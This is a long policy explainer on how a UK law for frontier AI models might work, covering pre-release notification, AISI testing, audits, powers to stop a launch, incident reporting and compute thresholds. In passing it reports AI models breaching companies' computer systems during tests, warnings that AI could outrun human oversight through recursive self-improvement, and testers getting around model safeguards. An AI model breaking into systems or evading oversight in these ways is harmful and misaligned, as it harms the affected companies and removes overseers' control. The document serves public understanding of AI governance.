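# Notification and Audit of Advanced AI Models Before Release: How a UK Frontier AI Law Might Work Alongside Incident Reporting

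## The UK position: voluntary testing without a frontier AI law

UK government scientists test many of the world's most capable AI models before release, but only with the agreement of the companies that build them. As of early December 2026, no UK law requires these companies to tell the government about a new model before releasing it, let official testers examine it, or delay a launch if the testers find something dangerous. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the UK a global leader in AI security research and noted that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI.

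Proposals to change this draw on a few possible requirements. Before launching a model, a company might have to notify the government, give testers access, undergo an independent audit or wait for permission. After the launch, it might have to report accidents. Which of these requirements the UK needs depends partly on how companies develop models and partly on what the voluntary arrangement already achieves.

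### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs for a user, so its developer (the company that trains it, not the businesses that build products on it) cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. A model that led the field eighteen months ago may no longer be at the frontier, and each law that uses the concept defines it differently.

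Developers train a model by running vast quantities of text and other data through a network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's numerical parameters, or "weights", until it responds well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A government could ask developers to notify it before they start a large training run, since they already know how much computing power they have set aside. But nobody can predict with much confidence at that point what the finished model will be able to do, so the notice would give better information about the project's size than about its dangers.

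Internal deployment often comes next. The developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code for its successor, while outsiders may not know that it exists. A government could ask for notice at this stage too. Breaches disclosed in 2026 gave it reasons to, because they did not depend on a customer misusing a product. Anthropic, a US developer, disclosed that versions of its Claude models had breached three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, as ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

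Release means making the model available outside the developer. Many launches begin with a limited release to selected customers, followed by a general release to anyone who signs up. Notice before the limited release would give an authority an early view of a nearly finished product, while notice before the general release would describe what the public will get, including the safeguards. The developer keeps changing the model after that, and an update may make it better at hacking, connect it to new tools or loosen a safeguard without changing its brand name. A law therefore has to specify which updates require a fresh notice.

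Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the weights are kept private, an authority that learns of a problem two weeks after launch can still ask the developer to switch off the model or a feature. Notice of an open-weight model is therefore most useful before the developer uploads the weights.

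### Notification, evaluation, audit, approval and incident reports

Politicians and companies often use words like "testing" and "oversight" for all of these measures. To see how they differ, suppose a developer finishes a model in March and plans to sell it from 1 June.

Under a notification rule, a developer writes to a public authority before launch with the model's name, the launch date and a summary of its safety tests. The authority cannot act on the letter unless the law gives it further powers. If the law also forbids a launch within thirty days of the letter, it creates a standstill period, which gives the authority time without requiring anyone's permission for the launch. Prior approval is a much stronger rule, because the model stays off the market until the authority consents, even after thirty days have passed.

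An evaluation tests the model. For example, specialists might have it attack a mock company network fifty times and count how often it breaks in. An audit checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states the risks they test for, the thresholds they use and what they do when a model crosses one. An auditor would ask for the records and check whether the developer ran the promised tests, and whether it ran them on the version it is selling or on an earlier one. The auditor may need evaluations for this, but a reassuring score on the mock network is not evidence that the developer keeps its promises in general.

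A developer files an incident report after the event. For example, if an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human supervision) built on the model deleted a hospital's appointment records in August, the developer would send the authority a notice. If hospital staff stopped the agent before it deleted the records, the event would be a near miss, which a reporting law could also cover.

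Of all these, what the UK has for frontier models is evaluation by consent.

### What AISI can and cannot do

The AI Security Institute, or AISI, carries out the evaluations. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour ministers renamed it in February 2025. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had over a hundred technical experts. Based on Associated Press figures in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its US counterpart receives. Voluntary agreements give it early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Narayan claimed in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier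 model from the major Western companies.

Voluntary testing has practical value. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. A developer that learns of a weakness privately has a strong reason to fix it before customers or criminals find it, and it may speak more freely to scientists who have no power to fine it.

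AISI is a research body within government and has no statutory powers. It cannot demand access to a model, inspect a developer's records, impose a penalty or delay a launch. If its testers concluded that a new model gives a novice serious help in making a dangerous pathogen, they could tell the developer and brief ministers. But the developer could interpret the same results differently and launch the next morning. Disregarding AISI would not break any UK law, and ministers have no power designed to stop the launch.

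The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that a developer that cooperates only by choice may launch a model AISI has not seen, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when officials consider a model less safe than the company does. AISI's access to new US models did lapse for 17 days in autumn 2026, after a request from the White House.

Other laws still let regulators act on AI products within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, the Competition and Markets Authority deals with market power, and Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. Successive governments have defended this arrangement by arguing that regulating the uses of AI, rather than the technology, leaves more room for innovation. This approach is reasonable for a biased recruitment tool, but it works much less well when the danger comes from a model's general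 abilities and arises before anyone has put the model to a particular use.

### From Bletchley to the missing bill

The voluntary system grew out of two international summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause serious harm. A smaller group of governments and leading developers also agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. Neither agreement created legal duties. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether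 it had met them.

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech later that month, which set out its programme, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

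In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law to make the voluntary testing agreements binding would come in 2025, but it did not. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to the government's wish to stay aligned with the new Trump administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies. By that summer ministers were discussing a broader bill for the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. That session opened in May 2026, but the King's Speech contained no frontier AI bill.

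### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, although he gave his AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. In August Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider binding regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, IBTimes UK reported, but he did not say what would count as failure. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

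Narayan's speech of 12 October was stronger in tone. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The companies had promised something close to this at Seoul, and his statement leaves the same gap, because the company still decides what "adequately" means.

He also argued that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Parliament created an inspectorate, with just four inspectors, in 1833. He concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. This is true, but the 1833 Act also gave its inspectors the right to enter mills and enforce the rules there. AISI has no such authority, although it has far more expertise than the four inspectors had.

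Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, told ITPro that the October package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

In November, a cyberattack took services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said that its speed and nature pointed to the use of AI tools. On 29 November AISI's directors wrote him a four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and he read from it to a committee of senior MPs the next day. The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They described as highly uncertain how far this will go, and whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive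 self-improvement. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course the abilities of AI could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

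The letter matters for how a law is designed as well as for whether to have one. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, during training and internal deployment. Its signs may become visible only once the process has begun, according to a summary of the letter in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report. If that is right, a duty that applied only at release would come too late for the danger that most worries AISI's directors, even if it worked well against the misuse of products on sale.

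Burnham answered with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

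The second guardrail suggests incident reporting and published safety information. It could extend to notification before release, though Burnham did not say when developers would have to notify. The third could mean audits, evaluations or both. None of the guardrails clearly includes a power to refuse a release. They are also aims for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Burnham hopes to secure while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. President Trump, whose country is home to most of the developers whose models AISI tests, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

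The newest development, the Dumfries House Principles, is even softer. King Charles launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and other companies attending. Under one principle, developers and the businesses that deploy AI would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). But the Ditchley Foundation, which helped to run the discussions, said that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

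### What ministers have promised, and what they will consider

The government has made some firm commitments. Burnham has said that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Florida in December, and that the government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the defences of essential services. The Budget committed another £500 million to a group of measures that includes testing frontier models. Burnham has also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but they can decline.

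The government's wording is much weaker on the measures closest to a frontier AI law. The Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said that the government would "explore" strengthening the cyber bill against emerging AI risks, including the loss of control over autonomous systems, and would "look at" how people might identify and report near misses. The only statement on new legislation for the models themselves is Narayan's "wherever necessary". None of these statements commits the government to a duty to notify before release, a statutory right of access for AISI or a power to stop a launch. The most definite promise of binding rules for frontier developers is still in Labour's 2024 manifesto.

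## The proposals for a UK law

In February 2024, before Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers, the Conservative government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* argued for eventually placing "targeted, binding requirements" on the developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Since then, researchers, a think tank, a peer and two parliamentary committees have proposed their own designs. They disagree mostly about how many companies the law should cover and who, if anyone, should be able to stop a release.

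### Narrow laws for frontier developers

Labour's original plan was modest. Peter Kyle proposed to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a statutory body at arm's length from ministers. Earlier in 2024, in opposition, he had said developers would have to hand over their test data and tell the government what they were testing for.

Developers that now give AISI's testers access voluntarily would have had to do so by law. But neither measure gives anyone the power to act on a bad test result, so a developer could still launch its model once it had given the testers access. The existing agreements also bind only the companies that signed them, on terms those companies negotiated. To cover new developers, or those that disliked the terms, Parliament would have had to create a general duty to submit models for testing.

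The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, also wanted a narrow law. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it advised making AISI independent but giving it no regulatory powers. The institute said a separate regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed", but noted a debate about whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, because safety standards and the science of the risks were still immature. It also wanted UK rules to be as consistent as possible with both US and EU rules. That has become harder, since the EU now has binding duties in force and President Trump dismisses the need for international guardrails.

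Immature science can also be a reason to create a regulator early and give it time to learn. One proposal from 2025 is for a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee only the most advanced AI development. A principle would require developers to understand and control severe risks, whereas an ordinary rule might require them to run a named hacking test before launch and stay below a fixed score. The regulator would judge whether a developer's methods were good enough, and could raise its expectations each year without going back to Parliament. However, developers could not be sure in advance that they had complied, and the regulator would need staff who can challenge the developers' own scientists.

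Oliver Ritchie, who researches AI policy, has argued for turning the promises companies made at the Seoul summit into legal duties, including the promise to hold back a model that exceeds their own risk thresholds. Companies would find it hard to call these commitments unworkable because they have already agreed to them, and the government would not need to write technical thresholds itself.

Because each company wrote its own limits, the law would hold developers to different standards. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and a second promises to withhold only a model that makes a successful attack likely. The second could legally release a model that the first would have to withhold. A developer could also loosen its framework shortly before a launch. A law of this kind would therefore need to set some minimum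 content for the frameworks and some control over changes to them, which would mean the government setting thresholds after all.

### Laws for AI in general

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a much broader law. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority to look for gaps between existing regulators, coordinate their work and accredit auditors. Ministers would have to make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint an AI officer and open its systems to those auditors. Anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used.

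The bill's reference to "any business" would include a hairdresser whose chatbot takes bookings, but the bill would not require OpenAI to submit a model for testing before release or report an accident afterwards. It is both too broad and too weak as a frontier law, though judging it as one is slightly unfair because Holmes has other concerns. He initiated a Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. One speaker criticised the government's "wait and see" approach, citing young people whose job applications AI rejects without their knowledge, and who would have little redress even if they knew. A law that covered only a handful of frontier developers would not address this problem.

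The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, shares this concern and wants far stronger powers to address it. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argued that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. For instance, a council that buys a tool for assessing benefit claims may be liable for a bias it could not have detected. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

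The Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposed bill would sort AI systems by risk and impose obligations on every company in the supply chain, with lighter ones for low-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, along with the development of AI powerful enough to escape human control. Systems posing a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. A single independent oversight body would test systems, block launches, order products off the market and provide remedies for individuals. The bill would also put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it.

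Requiring approval where there is a high risk to human rights suits products such as a face-recognition system or a benefits tool, because officials can see what the product is for. A general-purpose model may summarise minutes for one customer and screen asylum claims for another, so its risk to rights depends on how each customer uses it. Compulsory submission to AISI applies to the model itself, however it is used. Both AISI and the new body would carry out tests, so the statute would have to specify whose result counts.

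The government had until 14 November to reply. On 17 November, *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), an article from the law firm Brabners, described the reply as still expected.

### The Commons committee's design

The fullest proposal for frontier AI is *Guardrails for growth*, the November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It followed a hearing on 13 October, described in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies said they would not release unsafe models, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, but the evidence showed that their safety thresholds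 still differ.

The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to gain access to models.
3. Developers do not have to let anyone independent verify their safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment are too weak.
5. Developers can deploy a high-risk system without an independently scrutinised safety assessment.
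6. Developers have no general duty to report AI incidents and near misses.
7. No authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. People harmed by AI lack clear routes to redress, and the law does not settle who in the supply chain is liable.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

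The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator that can halt a deployment needs a standard to judge it by, or the developer will reasonably ask which rule it has broken. The committee gave ministers the job of setting acceptable risks because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator would enforce the limits ministers set. This would take the final judgement away from the companies, whose control of it is the main weakness in enforcing the Seoul commitments. Ministers would also have to state publicly how much danger they are willing to accept, which they may be reluctant to do.

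The tenth gap concerns employees' ability to speak up. Former staff told the committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage people from doing so. Evaluators see the model that the company gives them, but an employee may know that the company skipped a test or that an earlier version did something alarming.

To close the gaps, the committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. For example, a developer that launched a chatbot in June and gave it control of users' computers in September would need a new assessment, even if the underlying model had not changed.

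The new regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks the developer cannot control. The committee insisted that safeguards also apply during development. This responds to the danger of internal deployment, but it makes designation harder because a regulator cannot test a system that does not exist yet. To pause a risky training run, it would have to designate the system on other grounds, such as the computing power used or the behaviour of the developer's previous model.

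The committee did not think one law would be enough. It described five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misuse, and an international convention. Targeted rules cover only the dangers that officials have thought of. Under a general duty, a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told it to look for a particular danger. However, the duty gives developers little detail about what they must do day to day, so it works best alongside specific rules.

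Governments by convention answer select committee reports within two months, so a formal reply is due in mid-January 2027. The closest to a political response so far is Burnham's set of guardrails, announced twelve days after the report. Like the report, they cover incident reporting and independent checks, but they include no regulator. Ministers had already rejected an emergency shutdown power in September. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, a spokesperson argued that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Officials added that the government was exploring further "targeted interventions", which would have to be proportionate.

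### The designs side by side

In the table, "open" marks a point that the core of a proposal does not settle.

| Design | Covers | Notification | Testing | Audit | Power to stop | Incident reporting | Body that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's original plan | Developers of the most powerful models | Implied by testing | Binding access for AISI | None announced | None announced | None announced | AISI, at arm's length from ministers |
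| Tony Blair Institute | Frontier developers | Open | AISI | Open | None for AISI | Open | AISI, perhaps a regulator later |
| Principles-based regulator (2025) | The most advanced AI development | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | New regulator |
| Enforcing the Seoul commitments | Frontier developers | None | By developers, against their own thresholds | Open | Developers must hold back models above their own limits | None | Open |
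| Lord Holmes's bill | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | None before release | None required before release | By accredited third parties | None | None | AI Authority |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | All AI, graded by risk | Implied by approval and submission | AISI and the oversight body | Due diligence along the supply chain | Block a launch or withdraw a product | Central contact point for concerns | New oversight body, with a statutory AISI |
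| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Implied by assessment before deployment | Evaluators have a right of access | Independent verification of safety claims | Pause, delay, prohibit or suspend | Incidents and near misses | New regulator, with AISI as adviser |

None of these designs centres on a simple duty to notify. Where notification appears, it follows from a more demanding requirement, since an authority cannot test or approve a model it does not know about. A government that finds the two committees' bills too ambitious could still enact the notification duty alone.

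### Should AISI become the regulator?

Both committees would leave AISI as a testing body and give enforcement to another organisation. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risks of superintelligence, instead proposed in a briefing that AISI become an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models.

This makes practical sense because AISI already employs people who can test these models, and a new regulator would compete with AISI and the developers for the same small pool of specialists. The scientists who found a danger could also act on it at once, without first having to persuade another agency.

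Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports an exchange in the House of Lords that shows the frustration behind such proposals. A peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. According to the peer, Anthropic released the models anyway. The peer asked the government to give AISI the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand. This does not prove that Anthropic ignored the results, since it may have fixed the worst weaknesses. A weakness is also less alarming if finding it takes experts weeks than if an amateur could do so in an evening.

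The main argument against giving AISI more power is that companies would become less candid. Much of what AISI needs is hard to specify in a statute, such as an early version of the model, a version without its refusals, or an engineer's guess about which safeguard is most likely to fail. An engineer can share that guess with a scientist who wants to help fix the problem. But if the scientist's employer can fine the company or block a launch worth billions of pounds, lawyers will want to review the engineer's emails first. AISI would then get only what the law required, and not until the deadline.

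This seems plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate because AISI has never had such powers. Present cooperation also has limits. The White House's request interrupted AISI's access in the autumn, even though AISI had no power to punish anyone. Candour is also less useful if a developer can launch a model despite a warning.

The usual reply is to separate AISI from the regulator and limit what information passes between them. Suppose an engineer tells AISI that a filter against biological misuse fails on questions in certain languages. If the company repairs the filter, AISI would keep the conversation confidential. If the company decides to launch the model without repairing it, the law would let AISI warn the regulator that the model has a serious unresolved weakness. The regulator would then use its own powers to demand evidence, and would not use the engineer's remark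 to impose a fine.

Parliament has set similar limits before. The Health and Care Act 2022 bars the Health Services Safety Investigations Body from disclosing most of what hospital staff tell its investigators, but allows disclosure when necessary to address a serious and continuing safety risk. Keeping investigators separate from the regulator costs money, however, and in 2025 ministers agreed to make that body a distinct branch of the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals.

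If AISI may share almost nothing with the regulator, the regulator has to repeat AISI's tests with less expertise, which wastes the weeks before a launch, but if AISI may share everything, companies will treat the two organisations as one. The rule about serious unresolved risks therefore matters more than whether the bodies have separate offices. With such a rule, separation looks better because it preserves most of the informal exchange and still lets someone act.

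Separating AISI's role from the regulator's would not fully preserve AISI's cooperative relationship with developers. Once the law compels a developer to hand over a model, AISI's access no longer depends only on the developer's consent, whoever imposes the penalties. If AISI also pursued companies that refused access, it would be doing the regulator's job. To keep the roles separate, AISI would report the refusal and leave enforcement to the regulator.

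### Regulating models or their uses

These proposals would regulate AI models themselves, whereas the government generally prefers to regulate their uses. In April 2026 a parliamentarian asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

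The argument for relying on existing regulators is stronger than campaigners for a frontier law sometimes admit. The same model can draft a wedding speech or recommend a dose of insulin, and a medical regulator knows far more about the second task than an AI regulator would. Ludlam and colleagues worried that a single body for every sector would lack this specialist knowledge and impose one set of rules on very different industries. Some existing regulators also think they can manage. According to Mondaq, the Information Commissioner's Office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

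The objection to a single regulator counts against the human rights committee's bill much more than against a narrow frontier law. A frontier regulator needs to know whether a model can break into networks or help someone make a pathogen, and no sector regulator has the job of finding that out before release. It does not need to know how hospitals calculate doses. But even a perfect frontier law would not help the rejected job applicant. The two levels of regulation deal with different harms, and Narayan's phrase "vast majority" allows for a few models that need both.

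### The objection about growth

Technology companies have long warned that regulation could stifle innovation in the UK. Ludlam and colleagues explain that one version of this worry arises because developers keep updating AI products, so the products never reach a final form. If every update needed fresh approval, a company that improves its model weekly would always be waiting for approval, and UK customers might get new versions months after everyone else. The Commons committee proposes reassessment only after a "material" change. This is sensible, but its value depends on how "material" is defined, and nobody has yet written that definition.

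The cost also depends on who has to comply. A representative of the trade association techUK said in evidence published by UK Parliament that it has about 1,000 members, around two-thirds of them small or medium-sized businesses. A law for frontier developers would place direct duties on almost none of these firms. Holmes's bill would cover every member that used AI, and the human rights committee's bill could cover many, with lighter obligations where the risk is low.

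The largest developers no longer oppose regulation as such. OpenAI now calls for mandatory safety requirements, independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation that included audits and independent evaluators, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported. TechRadar pointed out that expensive compliance can protect a rich company from poorer rivals. This is a reason to examine these companies' proposals in detail, but it also makes it harder to claim that any binding rule would drive them away.

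Delaying a law also has drawbacks. A speaker in a January 2026 debate complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). A firm deciding where to open a laboratory may prefer a moderate law to three more years of not knowing what the rules will be.

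The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further and argues that safeguards would increase growth, because people and businesses will not adopt AI that they do not trust. Using productivity estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it calculated that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But that estimate does not show how much of the gain depends on a frontier law. A small business deciding whether to let AI handle its invoices probably cares more about errors and data leaks than about pathogen tests. Narayan has also said, in published evidence to the UK Parliament's human rights committee, that the UK will capture the benefits of AI only if people trust it enough to adopt it, but he has not concluded from this that a law is necessary. Preventing harm is a stronger argument for a frontier law, and growth is a reason to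 keep the law narrow.

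## Which developers and models would be covered, and how the law would reach companies abroad

A law on frontier developers has to define which companies it covers. Labour's manifesto referred to a "handful of companies", which is too vague for a court to apply. The Commons committee's phrase "designated high-risk systems" leaves the choice to whoever designates them. Narrowing the definition to avoid burdening small firms could leave out a dangerous model. The definition must also work for companies in the US and China, because most frontier developers are foreign.

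### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators can base the law's coverage on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company or what the model can do, or they can let an official decide case by case. Existing laws combine these tests in different ways.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers plan this figure in advance, so they know early whether the law will apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that this test keeps the burden on industry low, since only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year.

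Company size is even easier to check. California's SB 53 puts extra duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Alphabet's revenue would therefore count when deciding whether its subsidiary Google DeepMind is covered. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that cross both the compute and the revenue thresholds. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

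The EU's underlying test is capability. Under *Article 51* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model exceeds the compute figure may argue that it lacks them.

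Capability is the closest of these measures to the danger, but a capability test comes too late to cover a training run. The developer also runs most of the early tests, so it could avoid regulation by testing its model half-heartedly and reporting a low score.

Designation lets officials deal with models that the other tests miss. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a recent US executive order sets no compute threshold for its voluntary frontier-model scheme and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to choose which models are covered. Designation is flexible, but a developer may not know in advance whether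 it will apply, and companies will lobby a minister who designates them one at a time.

| Law | Model test | Company test | Designation of other models | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | None | By the Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | None | Since January 2026 |
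| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | None | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | None | Signed in July 2026; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Someone also has to keep the compute thresholds up to date. Crowell cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by 2030.

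The Commission has a legal duty to amend its threshold when necessary. California's legislators dropped a plan to let the state's Attorney General redefine who is covered, and now rely on annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Tony Blair Institute advised leaving thresholds out of the UK Act and delegating them to expert authorities. If Parliament put the purpose in the Act and left the numerical threshold to regulations, ministers could change the threshold without a new bill, and Parliament could still reject the change.

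### A worked estimate of training compute

Researchers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

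DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only 49 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

**6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations**

This is about 3% below the EU threshold and about a tenth of the American one. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ and put the model above every threshold.

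The 3% margin is too small to show whether the model crossed the EU line, because the formula is approximate and the estimate covers only the initial training. DeepSeek then trained separate expert models in areas such as mathematics and coding and combined them into one. The EU Act counts this kind of work. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes a recital, or explanatory passage, that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before deployment. A modest amount of further training would take the model over the EU line. To reach the American line, DeepSeek would have had to use more than nine times as much computing power in later training as in the initial training.

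DeepSeek estimated in its report that the model's reasoning trailed the leading models by three to six months. If that is right, a model only a few months behind the frontier would probably not qualify as a frontier model under the three state laws, even though anyone can download it. The example also depends on figures that DeepSeek chose to publish. A regulator would need a legal right to see a more secretive developer's training records.

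### Why compute thresholds are getting weaker

Compute thresholds assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. But developers can also use more computing power when the model is run (inference), letting it reason at greater length or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that enough computing at inference might cut the training needed for an ability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. These figures are illustrative, but DeepSeek's results point the same way. By the same formula, its smaller V4-Flash model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. With longer reasoning, it did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but it was weaker on knowledge and on the most difficult agent tasks.

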